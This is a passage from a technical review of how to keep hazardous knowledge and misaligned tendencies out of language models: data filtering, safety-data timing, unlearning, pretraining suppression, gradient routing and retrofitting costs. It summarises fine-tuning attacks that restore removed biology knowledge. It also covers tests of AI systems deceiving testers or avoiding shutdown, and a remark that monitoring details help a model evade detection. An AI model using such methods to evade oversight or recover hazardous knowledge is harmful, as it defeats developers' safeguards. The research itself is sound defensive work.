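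In 2026, three teams published experiments in which they pretrained models from scratch and introduced safety material at different points in the run. None filtered only the last stages of an otherwise unfiltered run, so their results apply to late-stage filtering only by analogy.

### Safety data from the start, or later

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They trained each model only on safe text until a chosen point, then added harmful web pages that they had altered. They used a language model to rewrite some pages, keeping the facts while explaining the danger, and to turn the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a special tag through harmful pages so that the model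 would learn to associate the tag with danger.

The models received safety data from the start of training, from 20 per cent of the way through, from 60 per cent, or not at all. Glarou and Jaggi used the same start times for suppressing knowledge. The model that received no safety data had in effect been trained with harmful text in general filtered out for the whole run.

The team generated answers with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam extends ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly drops the half with the highest predicted probability that the tag comes next.

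| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Against text strings optimised to make the model comply | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. It was also no better in general ability, averaging 36.1 per cent on seven standard tests against 37.2 per cent for the model given safety data from the start. The differences between models that began safety training at different times were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, a kind of harmless training that often makes models less likely to refuse.

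The start time also determined how much safety data a model saw, a problem for any comparison of timing. A model that started safety training 60 per cent of the way through saw only two fifths as much safety data as one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, so timing must matter as well. But the experiment cannot rule out that a medium amount of safety data is best whenever it arrives.

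The good results for a 20 per cent start do not support switching on a filter 20 per cent of the way through training. These runs used filtered data first and added the altered harmful text afterwards, whereas late-stage filtering puts the filtered data last.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. They used the same architecture and token budget as O'Brien and colleagues, and their unfiltered models started from that team's unfiltered model, saved just before annealing. A test of late-stage biology filtering would need the same starting point.

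The test has 4,174 questions. Each one describes a situation facing an AI system and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the system's developers intend. Examples include deceiving the people testing the system and avoiding shutdown. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action half the time. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of short documents in which an AI meets a similar situation and chooses well or badly. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

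The researchers added the documents about good choices in one of three ways. The documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens throughout pretraining and annealing (5.5 billion tokens), 1 per cent of annealing alone (0.5 billion), or half of a short stage of continued pretraining (also 0.5 billion). The researchers repeated this on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI (about 9 per cent of pretraining documents and 8 per cent of annealing documents). Every model then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions.

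| Documents about good choices | Base model, unfiltered | Base model, filtered | Post-trained, unfiltered | Post-trained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 30.9% | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Annealing only | 6.0% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 11.9% |

In the unfiltered base models, the later the documents came in training, the more they helped. After post-training, however, the model trained on them throughout did best, continued pretraining came close behind, and annealing alone did clearly worse. The model trained on them throughout received eleven times as many documents, so its lead could come from amount as well as timing.

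Filtering helped most when the team added no documents, cutting the base model's rate by 14 points, though only 4 points of that reduction remained after post-training. When the team did add documents, filtering changed the base models' rates by at most 5 points, and made them slightly worse in the continued pretraining case. After post-training, these filtered and unfiltered models differed by 2 to 4 points in either direction, and the differences depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model with continued pretraining did 3 points better than its filtered counterpart, reversing the result in the table. The team trained only one model per condition, so differences this small may be noise.

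A comparison using the documents about bad choices tests the effect of early exposure more directly. One model was trained on these documents only during annealing. A second model had the same annealing but had already been trained on ten times as many of these documents in pretraining. The second model picked the misaligned action less often, at 51 per cent against 67 per cent before post-training and 27 per cent against 45 per cent after it. Its 27 per cent was also lower than the rate for the unfiltered model with no added documents.

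Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They could not explain why the early-exposed model improved sharply at the start of annealing, while it was still being trained on text about misbehaviour. Whatever the cause, a similar effect for knowledge seems very unlikely, because training a model on ten times as much virology should not leave it knowing less of the subject.

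The effects persisted through 728 million tokens of further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, but they did not protect against fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. That fine-tuning made all four of the team's main models misaligned on unrelated questions too, regardless of their pretraining.

### The same reflections, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) deals with the dose problem directly. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 principles for an AI assistant. They then used a language model to write a short comment on each of about 51 million training documents, a tenth of the corpus, in the assistant's voice and guided by those principles. These reflections, which were added to the documents, average 53 tokens and make up about half a per cent of the training text.

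The team trained one model on the reflections from the first token onwards, another on the same reflections only during annealing, and a third on them at both stages. They trained two comparison models without reflections, and for one of these they also removed all documents rated harmful, which made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens. They trained all five models at two scales, 1.7 billion weights with 100 billion tokens and 3 billion weights with 500 billion tokens, and gave every model the same post-training.

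At the larger scale, the model trained with reflections from the start chose the action that fits the constitution in 67 per cent of test questions, against 55 per cent for the ordinary model. On moral dilemmas that the training text never targeted, it chose a risky action 18 points less often than the ordinary model. Adding reflections only during annealing brought no improvement on the dilemmas. The early start led the late one on the dilemmas by about 4 points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger, so a researcher who tested only the smaller scale could easily have concluded that timing made no difference to these choices.

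Reflections at any stage made the models harder to trick into harmful answers, but for refusals, annealing alone worked as well as an early start or slightly better. Refusals were also easier to undo. When the researchers trained the models further on chemistry teaching material, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent in every version tested. The models with an early start kept their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, though their scores fell too. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry ones prevented most of the damage.

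The early model had almost no advantage before post-training. It scored 52 per cent on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 49, a difference that could be due to chance. On the dilemmas they differed by less than 3 points. The gaps of 12 and 18 points appeared only after post-training, and on the dilemmas the early model's extra gain depended on post-training answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

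Minder and colleagues also removed from post-training every example that cited certain principles. The early model still cited those principles at about a fifth of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. The early model had therefore retained something specific from pretraining that was absent from post-training.

The annealing-only model may have done worse partly because it learned the documents and the reflections on them at different times, which weakens the conclusion about timing. When it was given the reflections, it trained only on them and used the surrounding documents as context. When the team introduced reflections early at the smaller scale but did not train the model on the harmful documents themselves, most of the advantage on the constitution questions disappeared.

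Tice and colleagues concluded that late insertion captures most of the benefit, while Minder and colleagues concluded that it misses the most important part. Differences between their tests probably explain some of the disagreement. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI systems in predicaments similar to those in the test questions, and the questions without matching documents cover the same themes. The dilemmas in the persona study were further from the training text. Late training may be enough for behaviour that the training text demonstrates directly, while an early start may matter more when the model has to extend a principle to new cases. No one has varied both the timing and the similarity between tests and training text in the same experiment.

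### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Removing harmful text produced the least safe base model in one of these studies, yet removing dual-use biology text from an entire training run held up well against a long attack. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts but not general tendencies, which could explain both results. Other researchers had suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it, but O'Brien's team thinks this is true only of tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests.

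They tested this idea on a model whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic text. It withstood fine-tuning little better than its unfiltered counterpart and did worse against examples in the prompt. Both models came from the project that had created the altered safety data used by Sam and colleagues. The fine-tuning attack used 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the team then tested the models on 250 new requests. Circuit breaking protected both models well, although in the biology experiments fine-tuning had undone circuit breaking far sooner than it undid filtering.

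The weak result for filtering fits the hypothesis. Any fluent model can already write a helpful-sounding answer, so an attacker who wants compliance only has to change how the model responds, while one who wants virology knowledge has to supply the missing information. But the two sets of experiments also differ in model size, filter and type of test, and any of these could explain part of the contrast.

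The persona study offers some independent support. At the larger scale, the model that skipped harmful documents ranked values much as the ordinary model did, with learning and creativity at the top. At the smaller scale, the model that skipped them scored 30 per cent on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 26 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it changed a tendency. With the filter, the base model picked the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time instead of 45. Ignorance alone would have pushed the rate towards 50 per cent, so the filtered model was not just guessing. The filter probably worked because stories and arguments about rogue AI form a topic with its own vocabulary, which a keyword list can find, whereas toxic text is not confined to one topic.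 The effect of filtering may therefore depend on how concentrated the source text is, and text that teaches knowledge is usually more concentrated than text that teaches behaviour.

Post-training adds a second difference between behaviour and knowledge. It contains many examples of how an assistant should behave, so it can fill or overwrite a behavioural gap left by filtering, and it shrank the 14-point gap to 4. Ordinary post-training contains very little virology, so a gap in virology knowledge should survive it much better. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure this because they left post-training out of their main experiments.

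Tice and colleagues found that filtering added little benefit beyond that of their documents about good behaviour, but they still see a use for it in removing detailed text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A model would need to know those details to avoid detection, and they appear in relatively few places.

### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

The poor result for training on safe text alone comes from a test of whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so it is not evidence against filtering dual-use biology. A developer can remove the technical material and still train the model to refuse, and has reason to do both, because a filtered model can use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. The result suggests keeping text that explains why misuse is wrong, so a filter for hazardous knowledge should remove technical content, not every mention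 of a dangerous subject.

Adding half a billion tokens of well-chosen text near the end of training can change what a model does, because the model learns from them. This is not evidence for late-stage filtering, which leaves in place whatever the model learned earlier. The late insertions are, however, a reason for caution about hazardous text in the final stages, which may have an outsized effect. The documents about bad choices did much more damage in continued pretraining than when spread over the whole run, though extending that result from behaviour to knowledge is an inference.

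None of the three teams measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore excluded knowledge, so their percentages don't show how much late-stage and whole-run filtering differ in durability. The persona study's most transferable finding is that two base models that looked almost the same were very different after further training. Similarly, a late-stage filtered model could look as safe in tests at release as a fully filtered one. In the persona study, the difference on the dilemmas emerged only when the later training matched the early text, and someone who fine-tunes a model to recover hazardous knowledge will choose matching text on purpose.

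## Suppressing knowledge during training and removing it afterwards

Besides filtering the training data, a developer can change the weights directly to suppress knowledge during training or remove it afterwards. A short fine-tuning run usually restores knowledge removed after training. Suppression during pretraining has lasted much longer in experiments, though so far only with medical knowledge and models of up to about a billion weights.

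### Two ways to remove knowledge from a finished model

Li and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, together with the WMDP test, and it has become the usual baseline in studies of durability. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which later layers use to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model to produce useless hidden states at one chosen layer whenever the text is hazardous. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

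loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state of token t, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. The first term pushes the hidden state of every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. In the second term, h₀(t) is the token's hidden state before unlearning, so the term penalizes any change in the hidden states of ordinary text, and α sets how heavily. Glarou and Jaggi, who followed Li and colleagues' recipe, changed only three layers this way, which left the other 23 layers of their largest model unchanged.

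Circuit breaking trains a model until its hidden states for hazardous text are at right angles to their original direction, without steering them toward a fixed target. The aim is to scramble the model's processing so thoroughly that later layers can't extract anything useful from it. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six layers spread through the network.

They also tried a harsher version. At each training step, an algorithm disturbs the model's hidden states in the way that best draws out the unwanted answers, and the model learns to withhold them anyway. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although the harsher one tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Adding either version to a filtered model made it more resistant to worked examples in the prompt and to disturbed activations, but improved its resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best.

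### How fast the knowledge comes back

Circuit breaking resisted O'Brien and colleagues' attack far less well than filtering did, and other researchers have since broken the same kind of safeguard within a few dozen fine-tuning steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a range of defences to Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and counted the fine-tuning steps until each version scored 60 per cent on the original WMDP biology test.

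At the highest learning rate tested, RMU and circuit breaking each lasted about 23 steps, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lasted about 66. The unmodified model started at 48 per cent and needed 10 steps, so RMU and circuit breaking added only about a dozen steps to the attack. The results depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, the RMU model was still at 56 per cent after 510 steps, so a researcher who tested only that rate could have called it durable.

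Rosati and colleagues also ran the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. Its score rose from 41 to 60 per cent in about 126 steps, five times as many as RMU took but far fewer than the 10,000 it withstood in the original study. They used the original test, which still contains questions that a model can answer by guessing cleverly, so part of the rise may not reflect knowledge. Even so, the gap in steps suggests that the original attack was much weaker than the strongest possible.

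Fine-tuning on harmless text also undoes much of RMU's effect, as it did with circuit breaking. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to three much newer open-weight models, then trained each on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. RMU cut Qwen3.5's biology score from 83 to 44 per cent, and the instruction training raised it back to 78. Intern-S2's score fell from 83 to 37 per cent, then returned to 82. Gemma 4 regained about two thirds of its loss. Computer-security scores recovered less, regaining between a third and two thirds of what RMU had removed.

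Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for this fragility. A model's hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only a little along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly moves the hidden states along the few dominant directions, and relearning moves them back along the same ones. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that the attacker reverses is

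recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the first, only about 2 per cent of the change along the second has gone.

The obvious remedy is to unlearn along the minor directions, so Xiao and colleagues subtract the dominant ones from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. They also use an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. They tested both on an 8-billion-weight model that scored 64 per cent on biology questions. A method resembling circuit breaking lowered the score to 30 per cent, but after fine-tuning on four fifths of the unlearned facts, the model scored 59 per cent on the remaining fifth. With the earlier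 technique added, it scored 30 per cent after the same fine-tuning, and with both techniques added it scored 26 per cent. The model's general ability barely changed.

Most of the gain on biology thus came from the earlier technique. To check their own addition, the researchers subtracted random directions or directions from the middle of the ranking instead, and those versions scored 29 to 30 per cent after the attack. The result also depends on how many directions are subtracted. With two instead of eight, the score rose to 37 per cent. An attacker with text about the hazardous subject could also train on the tested facts directly, and these scores do not measure how long that would take.

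Some defences try to slow fine-tuning rather than remove knowledge. Rosati and colleagues built one by rescaling a few of the model's weight matrices and inserting layers that cancel the effect on its answers. The model's error then changes so steeply with the weights that ordinary fine-tuning overshoots and ruins the model. With strong enough rescaling, fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tried. They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training with only a linear increase in the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so developers cannot rely on slowness alone to stop a skilled attacker.

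### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi call their method of suppression DETER. It adds reversed training steps to a run on filtered data.

Glarou and Jaggi use a classifier to rank documents by medical content, then remove the most medical fifth of the corpus, measured in tokens. They made the cut wide deliberately. On test documents, it removed 99 per cent of the medical ones, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical.

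Next, they set aside the most medical part of the removed text, 5 per cent of the original tokens, for suppression. They wanted precision here because a harmless document in this set would train the model against something useful. About 94 per cent of the documents in the set were medical.

Pretraining then runs as usual on the filtered corpus. After every 50 steps, the model takes one step on a batch from the suppression set, according to the formula

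θ⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ = Update(θ⁽ˢ⁾, ∇L_F(θ⁽ˢ⁾); c·η_t), starting from θ⁽⁰⁾ = θ_t

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for all the model's weights, and θ_t for their values after t ordinary training steps.
- L_F is the suppression loss. Glarou and Jaggi set it to minus the ordinary prediction error on the medical batch, so lowering L_F makes the model worse at predicting that text.
- ∇L_F is the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction of steepest increase.
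- Update is one step of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns a gradient into a change of weights.
- η_t is the ordinary learning rate at step t, and c multiplies it. A larger c means stronger suppression. The researchers used 5 for their three smaller models and 3 for the largest.
- s counts suppression steps taken in a row, from 0 up to S − 1. In the main experiments S is 1, so pretraining resumes after a single step.

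With a plain optimiser and S equal to 1, the formula reduces to gradient ascent, which adds c·η_t times the gradient of the prediction error to the weights, where ordinary training would subtract it. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model's general ability because nothing limits how bad the predictions can get. In DETER, the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps repair much of that damage. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six gentler objectives, including one that trains the model to imitate an early version of itself that lacked the knowledge, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between durability and general loss.

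An optimiser also keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps one set for pretraining and another for suppression. When the two shared a set, the model appeared to know far less about medicine at the end of pretraining, but almost all of the additional suppression disappeared within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing the averages also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology. DETER adds about 2 per cent to the computation and between a third and a half to the memory used by the weights and optimiser.

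The table gives results for the largest model, which has 1.03 billion weights. Recovery means predicting medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The last three columns give the change in prediction error before any attack, compared with that unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens to recovery | Multiple of filtering alone | Medical questions | Biology questions | General text |
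|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1.0 | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers at release, so a developer who went by those scores would choose it. But the attacker reversed it after 0.15 million tokens. DETER did slightly less damage at release, took 14 times as many tokens to reverse, and harmed biology performance about half as much.

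Timing accounts for much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same documents and suppression loss plus a term to protect general predictions. The attacker then needed at most 1.06 times as many tokens as for filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as many when the suppression steps were spread through pretraining.

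The multiple of 20 is partly due to filtering becoming less durable as models grew. The tokens needed to undo DETER rose from 0.39 million for the smallest model to 2.09 million for the largest, but fell as a share of pretraining, from about 0.017 per cent to 0.010 per cent.

DETER's results are less favourable on medical question-answering than on predicting medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. By the end, DETER's model still answered medical questions worse than the filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. The attack also harmed the suppressed model's performance on general questions more than the filtered model's. At 521 million weights, when the suppressed model had caught up on medical papers, its error on general questions was 0.71 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.15 for the filtered model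 when it caught up.

### When to start suppressing

Glarou and Jaggi started suppression at the beginning of pretraining, 20 per cent of the way through, or 60 per cent of the way through. They took one suppression step after every 50, 40 or 20 ordinary steps respectively, so that every model received the same number. They also lowered the suppression strength c for later starts, so that general loss came out about equal.

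| Weights | Start | Tokens to recovery | Multiple of filtering alone | Biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 0.39 million | 3.1 | +1.01 | +0.10 |
| 113 million | 20% | 0.38 million | 3.0 | +0.90 | +0.09 |
| 113 million | 60% | 0.47 million | 3.7 | +1.18 | +0.07 |
| 224 million | 0% | 0.47 million | 4.1 | +0.73 | −0.05 |
| 224 million | 20% | 0.71 million | 6.1 | +0.72 | −0.08 |
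| 224 million | 60% | 0.79 million | 6.8 | +0.96 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | 0% | 1.58 million | 13.5 | +0.70 | +0.17 |
| 521 million | 60% | 1.83 million | 16.0 | +1.02 | +0.22 |

Suppression that started 60 per cent of the way through training was the hardest to undo at every model size where it was tested. Starting at 20 per cent was no better than starting immediately in the smallest model, but clearly better in the model with 224 million weights. The 20 per cent start was not tested at 521 million weights, and the largest model was trained only with suppression from the beginning.

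Early suppression harmed biology less than the 60 per cent start did, and the gap grew with model size, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. On general questions, the early start was slightly worse in the smallest model and slightly better in the other two. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network early in training has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so a reversed step damages features those subjects also depend on. A larger network may separate them sooner and therefore tolerate earlier suppression.

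They also argue that starting early loses less durability as models grow. With an early start, the 521-million-weight model kept about 85 per cent of the late start's multiple, but the smaller models kept 83 and 60 per cent, so there is little sign of a trend. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

The late start's advantage is not explained by the frequency of its suppression steps alone. The researchers trained the smallest model with a suppression step after every 20 ordinary ones from the beginning. This model took two and a half times as many suppression steps as the late-start model, but its suppression was easier to undo, at 2.8 times the filtering figure compared with 3.7 times for the late-start model. However, the researchers had to make these steps weaker to keep general loss equal, with c at 2.2 instead of 3.8, so the late start may still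 owe its durability to stronger steps in the last part of the run.

A developer planning a DETER-style run has to give up some durability to do less damage to neighbouring subjects. For a model used in biology, the early start looks better at the largest size tested.

### What the medical experiments leave open

Two million tokens is about 1.6 million words, or twenty novels. Medical text is easy to find, so an attacker could collect that much in an afternoon. Whether needing twenty times the text would seriously hinder an attacker seeking weapons knowledge depends on how scarce good text on the subject is, which DETER's experiments do not address.

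Medicine is also a broad subject with a large vocabulary, which appears throughout the suppression set. A developer would have to train the model on real hazardous documents as negative examples, and Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much the choice of those documents matters. If the set left out part of the subject, suppression would cover that part only to the extent that its effect generalized. The same classifier built the set and labelled some of the test data, so both may miss the same material, though the researchers also used outside medical papers and examination questions.

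The largest model had about a seventh as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' model and is far smaller than current leading models. Glarou and Jaggi changed the suppression strength for it, which makes the trend across sizes harder to interpret. They did not test combining suppression with token filtering, which might protect question-answering better than either alone.

It is also unclear why recovery takes longer. Suppression may have left less medical knowledge in the model, or it may have arranged the weights so that medical fine-tuning is harder. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to later work. If the second explanation is right, Rosati and colleagues' proof gives reason to worry that a cleverer attacker would get around this difficulty. The attacks on DETER tuned the learning rate and schedule for each model but did not use methods designed to defeat it.

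### Gathering knowledge into parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing controls where in the network a model stores what it learns. The developer reserves some weights for a hazardous subject and lets documents on that subject update mainly those weights. The developer deletes the reserved weights after training and before release, but has to reserve them and label the documents before training.

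*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several versions of gradient routing and finds that its own, which stops hazardous text from updating the rest of the network, best balances losing the target subject against keeping the others. The original version wasted much of its training, ending the run with about the same errors as a weakly filtered model only a fifth of the way through. Glarou and Jaggi credit the improved version with resisting fine-tuning attacks and with beating filtering when the labels are imperfect. Labels normally are imperfect, and a filtered model quickly learns the subject if even a few hazardous documents get through.

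Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module are both active. The training step always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main network. Ordinary text always updates the main network, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally active too, so that the model works with or without the modules.

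The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). Removing a module left the model with about as little knowledge of that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. A developer can attach or remove any module after training, so one training run replaced five. A company that keeps its weights private could switch on the virology module only for vetted researchers, while a developer releasing the weights would publish the model without it.

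The stripped model withstood a fine-tuning attack about as well as the filtered one and substantially better than one that had undergone unlearning. The attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more text or computation to bring back some of the knowledge even in a filtered model. The result is still encouraging because half of the virology updates in this experiment also reached the main network, exposing the stripped model to the subject throughout pretraining. It is unknown whether that exposure would help an attacker with a hundred times as much text.

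Researchers can also add routing after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to modules added to a frozen model, and these modules collect unwanted behaviour during later training. This stops the model from picking up new unwanted behaviour but leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the frozen weights.

Jin and colleagues try to move knowledge the model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to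 its own experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to clean up what remains.

Qwen3.5's biology score fell from 83 to 32 per cent, and its general knowledge score fell from 82 to 77. Most of the general loss was in biology and health subjects. When the researchers put the deleted experts back, the biology score returned to 81 per cent, so the experts held much of the knowledge. Deletion alone cut Intern-S2's biology score only to 64 per cent, and the RMU clean-up then cut it to 30. Nearly two thirds of that reduction therefore came from RMU, a kind of unlearning that fine-tuning easily undoes.

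After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, the REX models scored 43 per cent on Qwen3.5, 55 on Intern-S2 and 41 on Gemma 4, well below the 61 to 82 per cent of the RMU models. But the comparison favoured REX, because the researchers trained the full model with the new experts attached and deleted them only at the end, so the router could keep sending biology to them during training. The result shows that a developer can post-train a model before release without bringing most of the knowledge back. Someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts, so any further training changes the weights that remain.

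## Options for a base model already trained on unfiltered data

Suppose a developer has trained a model as O'Brien and colleagues described, with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of annealing, but without filtering the data. The developer now wants to publish the weights and make the model take as much fine-tuning to attack as a filtered one would. Trying to give an existing model this durability is called retrofitting.

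By the earlier estimate, the narrowest filter would have flagged about 5.7 billion of the model's training tokens. Training the model took 15,600 GPU hours, or about $62,000 at $4 per GPU hour. The table shows what each retrofit would cost. For a leading model, the dollar amounts would be thousands of times larger, but each retrofit's share of the training cost would be about the same.

| Option | Further computation, as a share of the original run | Cost (dollars) | Flagged tokens the weights have trained on |
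|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | Under 0.1% | Under 100 | 5.7 billion |
| Continue pretraining on 50 billion clean tokens | 9% | 5,700 | 5.7 billion |
| Unlearn, reset the weights moderately, distil | 27–47% | 17,000–29,000 | 5.7 billion, partly overwritten |
| Return to the 20% checkpoint and resume with a filter | 80% | 50,000 | 1.0 billion |
| Unlearn, reset the weights strongly, distil | 80–107% | 50,000–67,000 | 5.7 billion, mostly overwritten |
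| Train anew with a filter | 101% | 63,000 | About 0.1 billion that the filter misses |
| Unlearn, distil into a new model | 133% | 83,000 | None directly |

### Unlearning alone

Unlearning needs only a small set of hazardous documents and a small set of harmless ones, but a short fine-tuning attack usually reverses it.

Newer methods do better against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test on a model with 7 billion weights. After ordinary unlearning, the model scored 26 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning on only 60 samples raised the score to 63 per cent. With an added training objective meant to make later fine-tuning less effective, the same attack raised the score only to 36 per cent. However, an attacker would probably use more than 60 samples, and Rosati and colleagues' proof suggests that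 a skilled attacker can get around defences that slow fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues repeated their own test in two model families, and their method reduced relearning in both.

A developer who needs the model for only one subject can remove nearly everything else. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models to make close to random predictions on text the models had generated, while training them normally on medical or mathematical material. In a model with 3 billion weights that kept its medical ability, prompts designed to get round its refusals succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 18 per cent before. Medical training without the forgetting step raised the success rate to about 60 per cent. The tests used prompts, so they don't show how the model would fare against fine-tuning. A medical model would also have to keep the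 knowledge closest to hazardous biology.

### Continuing pretraining on clean text

The developer can instead filter a new corpus and continue next-word training on it. Training on 50 billion clean tokens takes about 9 per cent as much compute as the original run. It does not undo the model's past exposure to flagged data, and only lowers that data's share of the total training data from 1.04 to 0.95 per cent.

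No published study has attacked a model treated this way. The closest evidence is in an appendix by Rathi and Radford, who trained models of up to 521 million weights and switched on token filtering at different points in the run. They measured the filter's effectiveness by the cut in an unfiltered model's training computation that would have the same effect. By this measure, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They describe filtering only towards the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

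If effectiveness kept falling at that rate, a filter covering only the last twelfth of training, as here, would be about 200 times less effective. In the largest model, filtering whole documents was equivalent to a 30-fold cut in computation, so a 200-fold loss would leave almost no effect. This is a long extrapolation, and prediction error at release may not predict how fast an attacker can restore the knowledge. Still, it suggests a short clean stage achieves little even before an attack.

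A much longer clean training stage might overwrite more of the hazardous knowledge, but another 500 billion tokens would take 91 per cent as much compute as the original run. With slightly more compute, the developer could train a new model without the hazardous data.

A developer who plans both further pretraining and unlearning should do the unlearning last, since Jin and colleagues found that ordinary further training reversed much of the effect of unlearning.

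### Rolling back to an early checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. A developer can roll back by loading an early copy together with the optimiser's running averages, filtering the remaining data, and resuming the original learning-rate schedule. If hazardous text was spread evenly through the run, returning to a copy saved after a fraction *f* of training requires repeating 1 − *f* of the run and leaves about *f* of the original exposure to that text.

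| Checkpoint | Cost | Flagged tokens already seen | Loss of filter effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.3 billion | 1.3-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 1.0 billion | 3-fold |
| 40% | 60% | 2.1 billion | 10-fold |

Only the 10-fold loss comes from Rathi and Radford's measurements. The other two figures are rough estimates based on the assumption that effectiveness falls at a constant exponential rate.

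Restarting from the 20 per cent checkpoint saves a fifth of the cost but may lose about two thirds of the filter's effect. By then the model has already read three times as many flagged tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attack. The 440 billion clean tokens that follow would presumably weaken what it learned from them, but early exposure can leave traces that speed up relearning, and no one has measured how long those traces last in a language model over that much further training. Restarting from the 5 per cent checkpoint involves much less exposure, but it saves so little that the developer might as well start from scratch.

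Rolling back makes more sense when the data did not arrive in random order. If the research papers came late in the run, an early checkpoint may be nearly clean, and the developer can check this in the training logs. A developer who discovers 20 per cent of the way through a run that the filter missed a topic might also consider restarting, which would cost about 12,500 dollars in this example for the 110 billion tokens already used. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually can't roll back, because few developers publish early checkpoints.

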